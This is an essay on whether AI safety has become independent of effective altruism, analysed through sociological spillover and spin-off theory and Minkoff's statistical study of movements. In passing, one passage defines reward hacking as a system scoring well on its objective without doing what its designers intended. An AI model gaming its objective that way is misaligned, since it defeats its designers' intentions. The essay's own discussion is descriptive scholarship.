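# Is AI safety becoming a movement independent of effective altruism? Spillover theory and the record of spin-off movements

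## Effective altruism, AI safety and what independence would mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement, named in 2011, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For roughly a decade EA supplied much of AI safety's money, many of its people and a good part of its ideas, so journalists and politicians often treat the two as one. Whether AI safety is now a separate movement, and whether it could continue without EA, are questions about how movements grow out of one another. Sociologists have studied such cases since the 1990s as spillover, the effect of one movement on another's ideas, tactics, leaders or organisation.

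### What the two movements are

A social movement consists of organisations, informal networks and individuals that share a sustained effort to change society. Most participants don't work for any of the organisations, and nobody keeps a full list of members. EA fits this description. The news agency AFP reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that EA has no leader or spokesperson, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it.

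The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found several EA organisations, gives the most careful definition of EA in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). He splits it into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project, acting on the findings. He tentatively defines "the good" as wellbeing, with everybody's counting equally.

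This definition doesn't include any particular cause. Members choose causes through cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide which deserve money and effort first. A problem ranks high if it is large, more work on it would help, and few people already work on it. Global poverty, factory farming and the risk of a global catastrophe have all ranked near the top. EAs' focus on AI is therefore a conclusion they could later revise. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health and development has received much more money for many years.

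*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set much of the early technical agenda for AI safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists its five problems as harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted), oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from training. Researchers have since added work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people intend), control (limiting the damage if it does not) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model).

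The AI safety *field* is the people who do paid research or policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The AI safety *movement* also includes the campaigners, donors and supporters who press for the same goal. The field can exist without a popular movement around it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Leicht described a well-funded push to build such a movement around the existing field, and thought it would probably do more harm than good.

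### How they joined

The worry about AI is older than either movement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. By the end of the 1990s, transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, were discussing such machines on internet mailing lists. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted essays to those lists before founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

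Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it turned only later to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders in the years up to 2012. Two other ventures from that period shaped what came later. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom became director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts that led to LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, an online group devoted to reasoning well.

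EA came mostly out of charity. AFP traces the movement's intellectual roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives far away. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance jobs to launch GiveWell, which measured how much good charities did. MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give at least a tenth of their income. A careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. On 3 December of that year, seventeen people chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for an umbrella body over the two Oxford groups, and the movement took its name from that body.

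The people concerned had already met. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that in 2007, the year of GiveWell's founding, several members of a community "that would later become identified with effective altruism" introduced him to Yudkowsky's views on AI. He found the subject fascinating. But the two movements stayed small and only loosely connected until about 2013, and money remained short after that. GiveWell's review *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The largest sum it mentioned was $10 million from Elon Musk, who was never an EA organiser, for the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers.

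Exchange between the two communities then increased. In June 2015 MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, left for the Open Philanthropy Project, a GiveWell offshoot that drew on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His research there was to include nutrition science. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) cited the move as an example of useful exchange between them. The same post explained that AI appealed to Open Philanthropy because its staff looked for interventions that were "important, tractable and relatively uncrowded". This is cause prioritisation, and AI risk fitted the last criterion because very few people were working on it in 2015.

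Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Timelines Wiki lists its 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, and a five-year, $55 million grant in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The OpenAI grant was about fifteen times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in 2015. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours also shifted toward AI. It began by advising people on high-impact work of any kind and now focuses on helping people make AI go well.

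### Parent or sponsor

A parent movement is one from which a spin-off drew its first people, money or ideas. On that definition, EA has a weak claim to be the parent of AI safety. The field's first ideas came from Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, its first staff from the mailing lists, and its first large donations from Thiel and Tallinn, all before EA had a name. EAs have sometimes claimed only to have supported the field. MacAskill, for example, counted among the community's achievements in 2016 "significant impetus and support" for technical AI safety as a mainstream area of machine learning research. *Mind the Gap!* likewise traces the origin of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes its later course as heavily influenced by EA.

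Anthis (2022), an early member, describes EA in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities. The oldest is the Singularity Institute together with LessWrong, and the others are GiveWell and its allied donors, the Oxford group, and Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If that is right, AI safety was one of the sources of EA. Anthis was active on Felicifia and covers it at length. Other early members put more weight on the Oxford group, which built most of EA's own institutions, but nobody seriously disputes that the Singularity Institute came first.

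The opposing argument is that two institutes with $1 million a year each, fifteen years after the first opened, did not make a field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the substantial formalisation of AI safety to the mid-2010s, when EA money also began to arrive in quantity. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described EAs using funds from donors like Moskovitz to build "their own insular universe" of nonprofits, research organisations, forecasting centres, conferences and web forums, and called the entire field "interwoven" with EA. It mentioned the rationalists only as a related niche that had lent the field some concepts. That gives the circle around Yudkowsky too little credit, but the article's account of who funded the growth is accurate enough.

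A comparison with EA's other causes strengthens this case. Global health and farm animal welfare had donors, charities and campaigners long before 2011, and most of the global health establishment would be little affected if every EA left tomorrow. AI safety had no such establishment outside EA and rationalist circles. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference, said that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He is not a neutral source, and his claim is a guess about what would have happened without them.

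AI researchers are a third candidate. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits them with sustained activism for safe and beneficial AI. It cites a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the 2017 Asilomar principles (signed by several thousand researchers), and new centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. However, signing a statement takes little effort, and Timelines Wiki places that centre in an ecosystem whose key funders were Open Philanthropy and Musk. The episode still shows that concern could spread among people with no stake in EA once somebody had paid for the meetings.

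On balance, EA supported the idea of AI safety but came much closer to creating the profession. This affects what would be left if EA withdrew. The older rationalist root might survive, but it is hard to say whether it is separate from EA. AFP calls rationalism a neighbouring movement that overlaps heavily with EA in membership and ideas. Tallinn was funding AI safety work before EA existed, yet Semafor introduced him as one of EA's most prominent backers. Counting him as an EA donor makes AI safety look more dependent on EA, even though the accounts are the same.

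### Three outcomes and four tests

People who say that AI safety has left EA behind can mean at least three things. It may have *outgrown* EA, with more people, money or public attention. It may have *separated*, with its own organisations, events and name, and members who no longer think of themselves as EAs. Or it may be able to *survive without* EA. None of these guarantees another. A student AI safety group that doesn't mention EA on its posters has separated, but if an EA foundation pays its organiser's stipend, the group might still close when the foundation does. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety now has "its own momentum and independent set of institutions", and that on campuses its groups are often displacing EA groups. That is good evidence of separation, but it doesn't show who funds the groups.

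In a weak sense, AI safety's survival is almost certain, since the Singularity Institute lasted for years on a handful of donors. A stricter test is whether the movement is *self-sustaining*, meaning that it could continue at about its present size after the parent movement's donors, recruits and organisations withdrew. Nobody has observed this for AI safety. The closest test was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a funder that had begun making AI safety grants that year. But other EA donors stayed, and within weeks OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought the subject a great deal of attention. The field's later growth is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a full withdrawal.

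Withdrawal is also plausible, because a movement that favours neglected problems has a reason to move on when they become crowded. In the same essay, MacAskill argued that an extra person going into neglected questions, such as the welfare of AI systems or the concentration of power in human hands, would generally do more good than an extra person going into technical safety.

Four tests, each with its own kind of evidence, can show how far AI safety depends on EA.

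| Test | What would count for independence | What would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and founds | Governments, companies and donors without EA ties cover most budgets; founders come from elsewhere | A few EA-linked funders cover most budgets; founders come up through EA organisations |
| Who joins | Most newcomers arrive through universities, jobs or the press | Most newcomers arrive through EA groups, events or career advice |
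| Whose ideas guide the work | People choose and defend the work on grounds that need no EA premises | The case for the work still leans on EA's cause prioritisation or its concern for the far future |
| Who supports it from outside | Unions, churches, professional bodies and politicians back it for reasons of their own | Its allies depend on EA money, or fall away when EA's reputation suffers |

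Money bears most directly on whether the movement survives, while its recruits and ideas are better evidence of whether it has separated from EA. Company salaries are hard to classify because they can be independent of EA's donors and still come from companies that EAs helped to found. MacAskill reported that some employers would start a technical safety researcher on about $1 million a year, including equity, which no EA donor has to fund. Yet the leading article *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (Hindustan Times) credits EAs with helping to start both OpenAI and Anthropic.

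What people call themselves is weak evidence of whether AI safety recruits independently of EA. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that none of its board members were effective altruists, but two months later Semafor counted three of the six as having deep ties to the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as EAs and now say only that they work on AI safety. EA still recruited them. Labels given by others can also mislead. MacAskill's essay quotes a list of thirteen influential figures in AI whom its compiler considers at the very least "EA-adjacent", and one of them is Yudkowsky, who was running his institute before EA existed. How people entered the field is better evidence than the labels they choose or the ones others give them.

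Ideas are harder to trace. Ahmed and colleagues, in an ethnography that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, found a community with roots in EA and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). Its close-knit networks and shared jargon gave it influence but also created a risk of everyone thinking alike. *Studying People to Study AI* adds that the field has since responded to such criticism by expanding to include technical AI governance and system safety. This wider range of topics is some sign of independence. A stronger sign would be newcomers who became convinced of the danger from AI without the argument about future generations.

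Outside support is easiest to judge when it comes under pressure, as it has in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked organisations with EA ties as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. Allies who joined for their own reasons have little cause to leave over such attacks.

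## The theory of spillover and spin-off movements

Meyer and Whittier (1994) introduced the term spillover in *Social Movement Spillover* and argued that movements grow out of other movements, form coalitions with them, and change the political and cultural setting in which others operate. The paper develops the theory through a single case, the influence of the American women's movement on peace activism in the 1980s.

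### Feminism and the nuclear freeze

The main peace campaign of that decade called for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Kleidman (1994), who took part in the campaign himself, dates it from 1979 to 1986 in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*. As Cold War tensions rose, staff members of existing peace groups formed a coalition, settled the campaign's goals and strategy, and created an umbrella organisation to run it. A small core of such groups had kept the American peace movement going since the First World War, and had launched campaigns for neutrality in 1936 and against atmospheric nuclear tests in 1957. Existing peace groups, not feminists, therefore started the freeze campaign, and feminists changed a movement that already had offices, paid staff and some sixty years of practice.

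Meyer and Whittier found that the women's movement changed the peace movement's ideas, tactics, leadership and organisation. Peace activists adopted feminist frames. A frame is the interpretation people use to make sense of an event and decide how to act on it. Facing South's *The Logical Conclusion* (1982) includes an example from a woman who had joined the Women's Pentagon Action, a feminist protest at the headquarters of the US military. She saw the Pentagon as a stronghold of male supremacy as well as militarism, and wanted to confront it with feminist nonviolence. Someone who accepts that frame has a reason to oppose the arms race whatever they think about missiles.

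Feminist tactics also spread into peace protest. The feminist periodical *Off Our Backs*, which the same article quotes, traced the guerrilla theatre at the Pentagon to 1960s feminists and to the Yippies, a group of countercultural pranksters. Women also took more of the leading positions in both the wing of the peace movement that worked through established institutions and the wing that preferred direct action.

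Finally, peace groups adopted structures that built on feminist methods for avoiding hierarchy. Kate Coleman, a 1960s antiwar activist, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that feminists had earlier left an antiwar movement that its mostly male leaders had made macho and violent. She thought the consensus method these women then developed became the model for protest politics generally.

It is hard to prove where any of these practices came from. *Off Our Backs* credited decentralised organisation to feminists and anarchists together, civil disobedience to the civil rights and antiwar movements, and affinity groups (small teams that protest together) to the antinuclear movement. A peace group with no formal leaders in 1983 could have learned to organise that way from several other movements. Meyer and Whittier used local and national data from both movements, which is better than relying on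 one movement's memories. But a study of one pair of movements can't show what the peace movement would have looked like without feminism.

### Four routes, and what to expect of EA and AI safety

Meyer and Whittier proposed that one movement can influence another in four ways: through coalitions, overlapping communities, shared personnel and a changed environment. If the theory holds for EA and AI safety, there should be visible evidence of each.

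Coalitions bring organisations from two movements to work on the same project, and the partners pick up one another's methods. *Between the Spillover and the Spillout* (Navrátil 2010), a study of Czech protest, treats this route as organisational networking. The Women's Pentagon Action did something similar on a small scale, giving some participants their first experience of actively working with feminists. The equivalent for EA and AI safety would be jointly run conferences, training programmes and institutes. If this route matters, safety organisations that worked closely with EA bodies should resemble them more than other safety organisations do, for instance in choosing projects by how neglected they are. If organisations with no EA partner choose projects this way just as often, the habit probably came from somewhere else.

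Overlapping communities pass on norms, values and vocabulary. *Social movement communities and cycles of protest* (Staggenborg, 1998) describes how feminists created such an overlap when they entered the peace movement. Another formed during the Gulf War of 1990–91, when feminists, gay and lesbian activists, ethnic groups and veterans of the Vietnam protests demonstrated together. One would expect EA and AI safety to share forums, friendships and jargon, and the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks and shared jargon. But the rationalist community overlaps with both, so a safety researcher who talks about expected value may have learned the term on LessWrong without any contact with EA groups. Habits more distinctive of EA, such as pledging a share of one's income or comparing AI risk with malaria as a use of money, would be better evidence of EA's influence.

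Shared personnel are people who belong to both movements or move from one to the other. Some feminists became peace activists in the 1970s and 1980s, and Staggenborg thinks that people who treat activism as part of who they are make such moves most readily. One would therefore expect some founders and senior staff in AI safety to have worked at EA organisations, and some people to have moved the other way, as Muehlhauser did from MIRI to Open Philanthropy. Staggenborg also notes that when a wave of protest subsides, new activists sometimes lose touch with the founding generation and miss out on its political experience. If shared personnel carry EA's influence into AI safety, then researchers who joined after ChatGPT, when the subject was already famous, should have fewer EA habits than those who joined in 2016, unless EA groups also recruited the newcomers.

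One movement can change the environment in which another works. Staggenborg's study of Bloomington, Indiana, describes how women won local offices in the early 1970s and many of them came to think of themselves as feminists. The first woman on the city council proposed the bill that set up a Commission on the Status of Women in 1974, which gave later campaigners on women's issues in the town an official body to approach. EA would have had a comparable effect if its grants and think tanks made officials and universities readier to take AI risk seriously. The effect can also be harmful. If outsiders see the two movements as one, a scandal in EA should hurt even safety groups that never had any connection with it.

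Some changes in a movement's environment are not spillover from another movement. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release, for example, came from outside both AI safety and effective altruism, so it is not evidence that either influenced the other.

The four routes leave out money, which is a serious gap here because EA's most visible tie to AI safety is its donors' funding. Navrátil does include material resources among the things that can pass between movements. Older research that Kleidman reviews suggests that organisations that depend on wealthy sponsors may moderate their goals and replace protest with lobbying and publicity. In one study he cites, Jenkins and Eckert argued that elites responded to the civil rights movement by funding its moderate, professional organisations, which helped moderate the whole movement. Others have disputed how far such arguments hold, and Kleidman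 himself found that paid staff can discourage, replace or help volunteers, often all within one organisation. Still, one would expect an AI safety movement that grew on foundation grants to be strong in research and policy work and weak in volunteers.

The original list of effects doesn't include goals either. *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* (Ring-Ramirez and Earl 2021) adds them as "agenda spillover", in which one movement takes up another's goals in a serious or lasting way. The clearest example here is EA taking up AI safety, the older cause, as one of its own. The usual picture, in which a parent movement shapes its spin-off, leaves out this influence in the other direction.

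### Initiators and spin-offs

In Meyer and Whittier's sense, spillover changes movements that already exist. Whittier's later survey, *The Consequences of Social Movements for Each Other* (2004), treated the creation of new movements separately. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Blackwell Companion to Social Movements (2004 edition) Annotated Contents*, a movement in her account has generative effects when it gives rise to spin-offs, later revivals of itself, or countermovements that oppose it. It has spillover effects when it changes the frames, identities and tactics of other movements.

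The term "spin-off" comes from Doug McAdam, a sociologist of the civil rights movement. In a 1995 passage quoted in the reference entry *Spin-off movements*, he distinguished a few "initiator" movements, which set off a cycle of protest, from the far more numerous spin-offs that draw their impetus and inspiration from them "in varying degrees". His examples of initiators were the American civil rights movement and Solidarity, the Polish trade union that challenged communist rule.

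McAdam thought initiators arise when there is an opening in the political system, while spin-offs depend more on culture, because an earlier movement has already changed how people think about protest and what they believe they can achieve. He added that a spin-off may start at a disadvantage, since the state is already busy with the demands of the first movement.

EA does not fit the initiator role well. It set off no wave of protest, and in its early years it mostly tried to persuade individuals to give money and choose careers. EA had not used up the government's attention before AI safety sought it, so there is little reason to expect the disadvantage McAdam described. The cultural half of his argument fits better. If AI safety is to some degree a spin-off, it should have inherited mainly a way of thinking, such as the conviction that a few well-placed people can do something about a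 neglected catastrophe. The words "in varying degrees" also allow the AI safety profession to be partly a spin-off of EA, even though the idea of AI safety is older than EA.

Staggenborg accepted the point about culture but objected to how McAdam had divided it up. She argued that culture probably shapes initiators too, and that people within a single movement respond to different things. Some watch for political openings, while others join because they like the community and its ideas. If that is true of AI safety, EA's departure would affect its members unevenly. A policy specialist who joined because governments had started to ask questions about AI would have little reason to leave, but a student who joined because of the people at the local EA group might well have one.

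### How Bloomington kept its activists

Staggenborg mainly studied how a movement carries on after the surrounding wave of protest has ended. She looked at what she called a social movement community, which includes campaigning organisations, unaffiliated supporters, sympathisers inside institutions, alternative services such as feminist health clinics, and cultural groups. Her case was the women's movement in Bloomington, a college town of about 90,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them students. She expected a movement to be hard to maintain there because so many residents leave every year. She interviewed 38 past and present activists in 1992 and 1993, observed the movement herself, and read local newspapers and feminist newsletters going back to the 1970s.

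Around 1970 it took almost no effort to join. One woman remembered going to all the rallies on the campus meadow whether or not the subject concerned her, because "it was sort of the thing to do". Feminists used events organised by other movements. At an Earth Day celebration in 1970, five women dressed as witches ran wailing through the crowd and interrupted a senator to protest against his part in hearings on the safety of the contraceptive pill. The umbrella organisation Bloomington Women's Liberation attracted several hundred participants. A women's centre on North Park Street gave newcomers an obvious place to go and brought lesbians who were not students into the movement.

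The centre closed in 1975, after the house it occupied was sold. The wider wave of protest was over by then, but the movement continued. It grew again in the late 1970s and early 1980s, helped by the national campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution and by alarm at Ronald Reagan's election. From the mid-1980s it was mostly dormant, with bursts of activity over issues such as abortion.

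Staggenborg explains the survival by what the movement had built for itself. During a wave of protest, activists from many causes share one general community, and each movement can recruit from it. When the wave ends, that common pool disappears, and a movement that wants to last needs a community of its own. Several things can sustain one:

- friendships and informal networks, which can outlast the organisations that produced them
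- cultural events such as music festivals, which tend to restore people's energy where political campaigning exhausts it
- places inside institutions, such as women's studies programmes at universities
- national organisations that send organisers, money and ideas for campaigns when nothing is happening locally.

Motives matter as well. Drawing on work by the sociologist Paul Lichterman, she expected people who find self-expression in activism to stay active after their group folds, though some would move to a related cause. She expected people who joined to defend a neighbourhood or an ethnic community to tend to return to ordinary life once the crisis passed. She suggested that communities containing both kinds of people might last longest.

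Her evidence is rich, but it comes only from Bloomington, where the movement survived, with no comparison to a town where feminism had died out. Some of the people she interviewed were recalling events from twenty years earlier. Indiana University was also a large and permanent source of students, meeting places and jobs.

The idea of a common pool is useful for understanding AI safety because EA has served as a general community from which several causes recruited, including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. If EA shrank, AI safety would need its own centres, gatherings and networks. The student groups that MacAskill describes as displacing EA groups on campuses may be the beginning of these. Jobs in companies, universities and government offices would also help sustain AI safety, but Staggenborg warns that movements based mainly inside institutions become less visible and struggle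 to organise collective action. The AI safety field might therefore continue while the wider movement of campaigners and volunteers faded. Bloomington's women's movement would fail the stricter test of continuing at about the same size, since for much of its later life it was much quieter than in 1970.

### Spillout

Meyer and Whittier mostly described what movements gain from each other, while Hadden and Tarrow (2007), in *Spillover or Spillout?*, asked what a movement can lose. They studied the global justice movement, which opposed the free-trade policies of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1999, trade unions, environmentalists and other groups that had worked separately, or even competed, shut down a WTO meeting in Seattle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the movement flourished in Europe and weakened in the United States.

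Hadden and Tarrow compared the two continents and collected their own data on organising in Seattle after 1999. They attributed the American decline to greater repression of transnational protest, politicians' linking of all kinds of transnational activism with terrorism, and activists' move into the campaign against the Iraq war. They called this last cause spillout, the "hollowing-out" of a movement when its activists shift to a related one with a different structure. The antiwar movement became the strongest in the country, and activists' energy shifted from global causes to domestic politics.

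The comparison with Europe is the best evidence. People protested against the Iraq war there as well, so a rival cause can't by itself explain why the American movement shrank. But the repression and the association with terrorism arrived at the same time as the antiwar movement, and one case can't show how much of the loss each caused. There is also some disagreement about how complete the loss was. An essay in Dissent's *The Legacy of “Anti-Globalization”* grants a "kernel of truth" to the view that the movement effectively ended within two years of Seattle, but argues that this dating distorts the movement's influence and its chances of revival.

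Navrátil's Czech study supports that caution. He counted a shift as spillout only if a movement's protests, the way it framed them, its alliances and its collective identity had all moved to the new cause and left the old one. Between 2003 and 2009 the public protests of the Czech global justice movement shifted towards opposition to war. The activists' shared identity did not shift, and Navrátil concluded that this was the main obstacle to a full spillout.

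In this case, EA is the movement at risk of hollowing out. One sign would be people who once identified as EAs and now say only that they work on AI safety. By Navrátil's standard, though, a new job or label is not enough. One would also want to know whether these people have stopped giving to EA's other causes, attending its events and thinking in its terms.

Spillout also complicates the question of independence. A growing AI safety movement beside a shrinking EA could still depend on EA for recruits, even though it looks like a spin-off that has outgrown its parent. If most newcomers to AI safety still came through EA groups, its growth would be using up its supply of future recruits, and the dependence would become visible only some years later. If they came mainly from computer science departments and the press, EA's decline would harm AI safety much less. Telling these situations apart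 requires knowing where the latest arrivals came from, not only how many people have moved.

### How far the theory reaches

Ring-Ramirez and Earl point out that virtually all spillover research begins with movements that the researchers already expect to have influenced each other. This makes them likely to find influence and prevents them from discovering it where nobody thought to look. Meyer and Whittier's pair is an example, since the feminist presence in the peace movement was easy to see. Systematic counting came late. Minkoff (1997) noted that nobody had yet modelled even the civil rights movement's effect on its successors, although everyone took that effect for granted.

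The pairing of EA and AI safety has the same defect. People study the two together because the connection is obvious, so finding all four routes between them would only weakly support the theory. A more demanding comparison would add related fields with different histories, such as pandemic prevention, which EAs have also promoted, and research on bias and discrimination in AI, much of which developed outside EA. If all three fields had similar methods and vocabulary, EA's influence would be a poor explanation for the similarity.

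Spillover theory is least useful for judging whether a spin-off can survive without its parent movement. It can help show that EA shaped AI safety, and how, but a movement can keep what it learned from another long after their ties end. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times reported that some people thought the feminists' consensus model still held, decades after the feminists had left the antiwar movement. Finding EA's ideas throughout AI safety would therefore be good evidence that AI safety grew out of EA, but rather poor evidence that it still needs EA.

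The freeze case couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because the peace movement was older than the feminist influence on it and had its own staff and organisations, so its survival never depended on feminists staying interested. McAdam explains why spin-offs begin, and Staggenborg describes conditions under which a community lasted in one town, but neither says how many independent donors, recruits or organisations a spin-off needs to survive without its parent. To work that out, researchers would need a set of spin-offs whose parents had withdrawn, including those that then collapsed.

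## Statistical studies of how movements affect each other

Case studies can show how one movement influences another, but rarely how much. A few sociologists have tried to measure this influence by counting protests, strikes or organisations over time and testing whether more activity in one movement predicts more or less in another. Their results are relevant to what a spin-off gains from its parent movement and whether the parent loses anything to it.

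### Civil rights and the women's movement

The usual test case is the American civil rights movement and the women's movement that followed it. Women who met sexism inside the civil rights and student movements left to form small, informal women's liberation groups. The movements were also linked through government. At a 1966 conference of state commissions on the status of women, officials refused to let delegates propose that the ban on sex discrimination in employment get the same enforcement as the ban on race discrimination. Several angry delegates then founded the National Organization for Women to lobby for women as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) did for Black Americans. The new movement also drew on much older women's associations, such as the League of Women Voters, where many of its leaders had learned to lead.

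Sociologists disagreed about what mattered most in how movements affect each other. Sidney Tarrow emphasised a demonstration effect, in which one group's successful protest shows others that the authorities will give way. Minkoff (1997), in *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, argued that organisations mattered as well. She mainly measured organisational density, the number of organisations active in a movement at a given time.

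Minkoff borrowed her reasoning from a branch of sociology that studies organisations much as biologists study populations. While a movement has few organisations, each new one makes the next easier to start, because it trains activists, attracts funders and gets officials used to dealing with such groups. Once there are many, they compete for members, money and attention, and each new one makes another less likely. She thought a movement's early growth could also help other movements, since a feminist group could use the people, contacts and methods of existing civil rights groups.

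To test this, she went through the first 23 editions of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national organisations, and recorded when groups appeared and disappeared between 1955 and 1985. She found 342 African-American organisations and 402 women's organisations. For protest, she used yearly counts that other researchers had taken from the *New York Times* index. These counts were broad, and the feminist ones included petitions and campaigns for legislation as well as demonstrations.

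### What the equations show

Minkoff analysed the counts with Poisson regression, a method for predicting how many times something happens in a period. Ordinary regression fits a straight line, which can produce absurd predictions such as minus three protests a year. Poisson regression assumes instead that each year has some expected number of events, always above zero, with the actual number varying by chance around it. The equation predicts the logarithm of the expected number:

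log(expected protests) = constant + b₁ × (first predictor) + b₂ × (second predictor) + …

Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, adding one unit to a predictor *multiplies* the expected number by e^b, where e is about 2.718. In the feminist protest equation, Minkoff estimated b at 0.030 for the density of Black organisations two years earlier. One more organisation therefore multiplies expected feminist protest by e^0.03, or about 1.03, an increase of 3%. Ten more multiply it by e^0.30, or about 1.35, which would raise the expected number of feminist protests in a year from 20 to 27.

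This estimate controls for factors including women's employment, public willingness to vote for a woman president, foundation giving and earlier feminist activity. Its standard error is 0.007, which gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten more organisations, from about 18% to about 55% more protest.

The founding of women's organisations followed a similar pattern. Each additional Black organisation was associated with about 2% more foundings, and ten more with about 21%. The uncertainty is greater here, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 1% to 44% for ten more organisations.

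Black protest itself had no detectable effect on the founding of women's organisations. Minkoff concluded that protest spread from the civil rights movement to feminists only when Black protest was frequent and Democrats were strong in Congress.

Her published coefficients support a weaker version of that conclusion. Each additional Black protest changes the logarithm of expected feminist protest by −0.014, plus 0.00006 for every seat of the Democratic lead in the House of Representatives. With no lead, one more Black protest is therefore associated with about 1.4% fewer feminist protests two years later. With a lead of 100 seats, it is associated with 0.8% fewer. The effect becomes positive only above about 233 seats, a larger lead than either party held between 1955 and 1985. Democratic strength seems to have reduced a dampening effect, but there is little evidence that it reversed the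 effect.

The result for organisations is therefore the more robust of the two, and the one that resembles EA's role in AI safety. EA ran few protests that AI researchers might have copied, but it had funders, career advisers and conferences that people could use when they started something new.

However, each additional *women's* organisation was associated with about 3% fewer feminist protests. Minkoff suggested that founding and running organisations takes resources away from protest. If the same holds for AI safety, rapid growth in institutes and think tanks would be poor evidence that a popular movement is growing around them, and might even slow one down.

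### When a movement gets crowded

Minkoff's theory also predicts a point at which competition takes over, and the founding equation shows where it lies. She included both the number of women's organisations, D, and its square, so that the effect of each new organisation could change as their number rose. In the simplest version of the equation, the relevant terms are

0.039 × D − 0.014 × D²/100.

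The effect of one more organisation is the slope of this curve, 0.039 − 0.00028 × D. With 50 organisations, one more raises expected foundings by about 2.5%, and with 100, by about 1.1%. The slope reaches zero at about 139 organisations, and with 200, one more reduces expected foundings by about 1.7%. Minkoff put the turning point at roughly 140, which the women's movement reached between 1971 and 1972.

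The figure of 140 is imprecise. When she added Black protest and Black organisations to the equation, the coefficients became smaller, and the same calculation gives about 111. It is reasonable to conclude that women's organisations became crowded at some point in the early 1970s, but the result doesn't support treating 140 as a natural limit for movements in general, or expecting AI safety to become crowded at the same number.

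By contrast, when Minkoff tested for a point at which additional Black organisations began to discourage women from organising, she found none. Within the range she observed, a larger civil rights sector kept helping the women's movement.

### Did the civil rights movement lose by it?

Minkoff also tested whether the women's movement affected Black activism. One hypothesis was that it reduced Black activism by drawing away resources and attention. The competing hypothesis was that civil rights organisations were protected because they had established themselves first.

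In a simple comparison, years with more feminist protest or more women's organisations tended to have less Black protest, with a correlation of −0.60 in each case. Taken alone, these figures might well suggest that the women's movement grew at the expense of its parent movement.

The correlation disappeared when Minkoff controlled for other influences on Black protest. Neither feminist protest nor the number of women's organisations had a significant effect on Black protest, and the women's movement had no effect on the founding of Black organisations. She attributed the decline in Black protest to the civil rights movement's own gains and to competition among its groups. Each additional Black member of Congress, for example, was associated with about 16% fewer protests, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

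The finding of "no significant effect" is modest because the study has so few observations. The estimated coefficient for the number of women's organisations is 0.0022, with a standard error of 0.0030. This is compatible with 100 more women's organisations reducing Black protest by about 30% or more than doubling it. The study found no evidence of displacement, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount, and Minkoff left open the possibility that new movements sometimes displace the ones they came from.

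### Limits of the data

The analysis rests on 31 yearly observations, and the fullest equations each estimate eleven coefficients from them. Many of the predictors also rose over the same decades, including women's employment, the numbers of Black and women's organisations, foundation funding and public support for a woman president. Regression separates their effects using years when they moved differently, and there were few of those. Minkoff tested for a general time trend and found none. Still, Black organisations grew fastest in the early 1970s, when women were founding the most organisations, so a third cause could have driven both.

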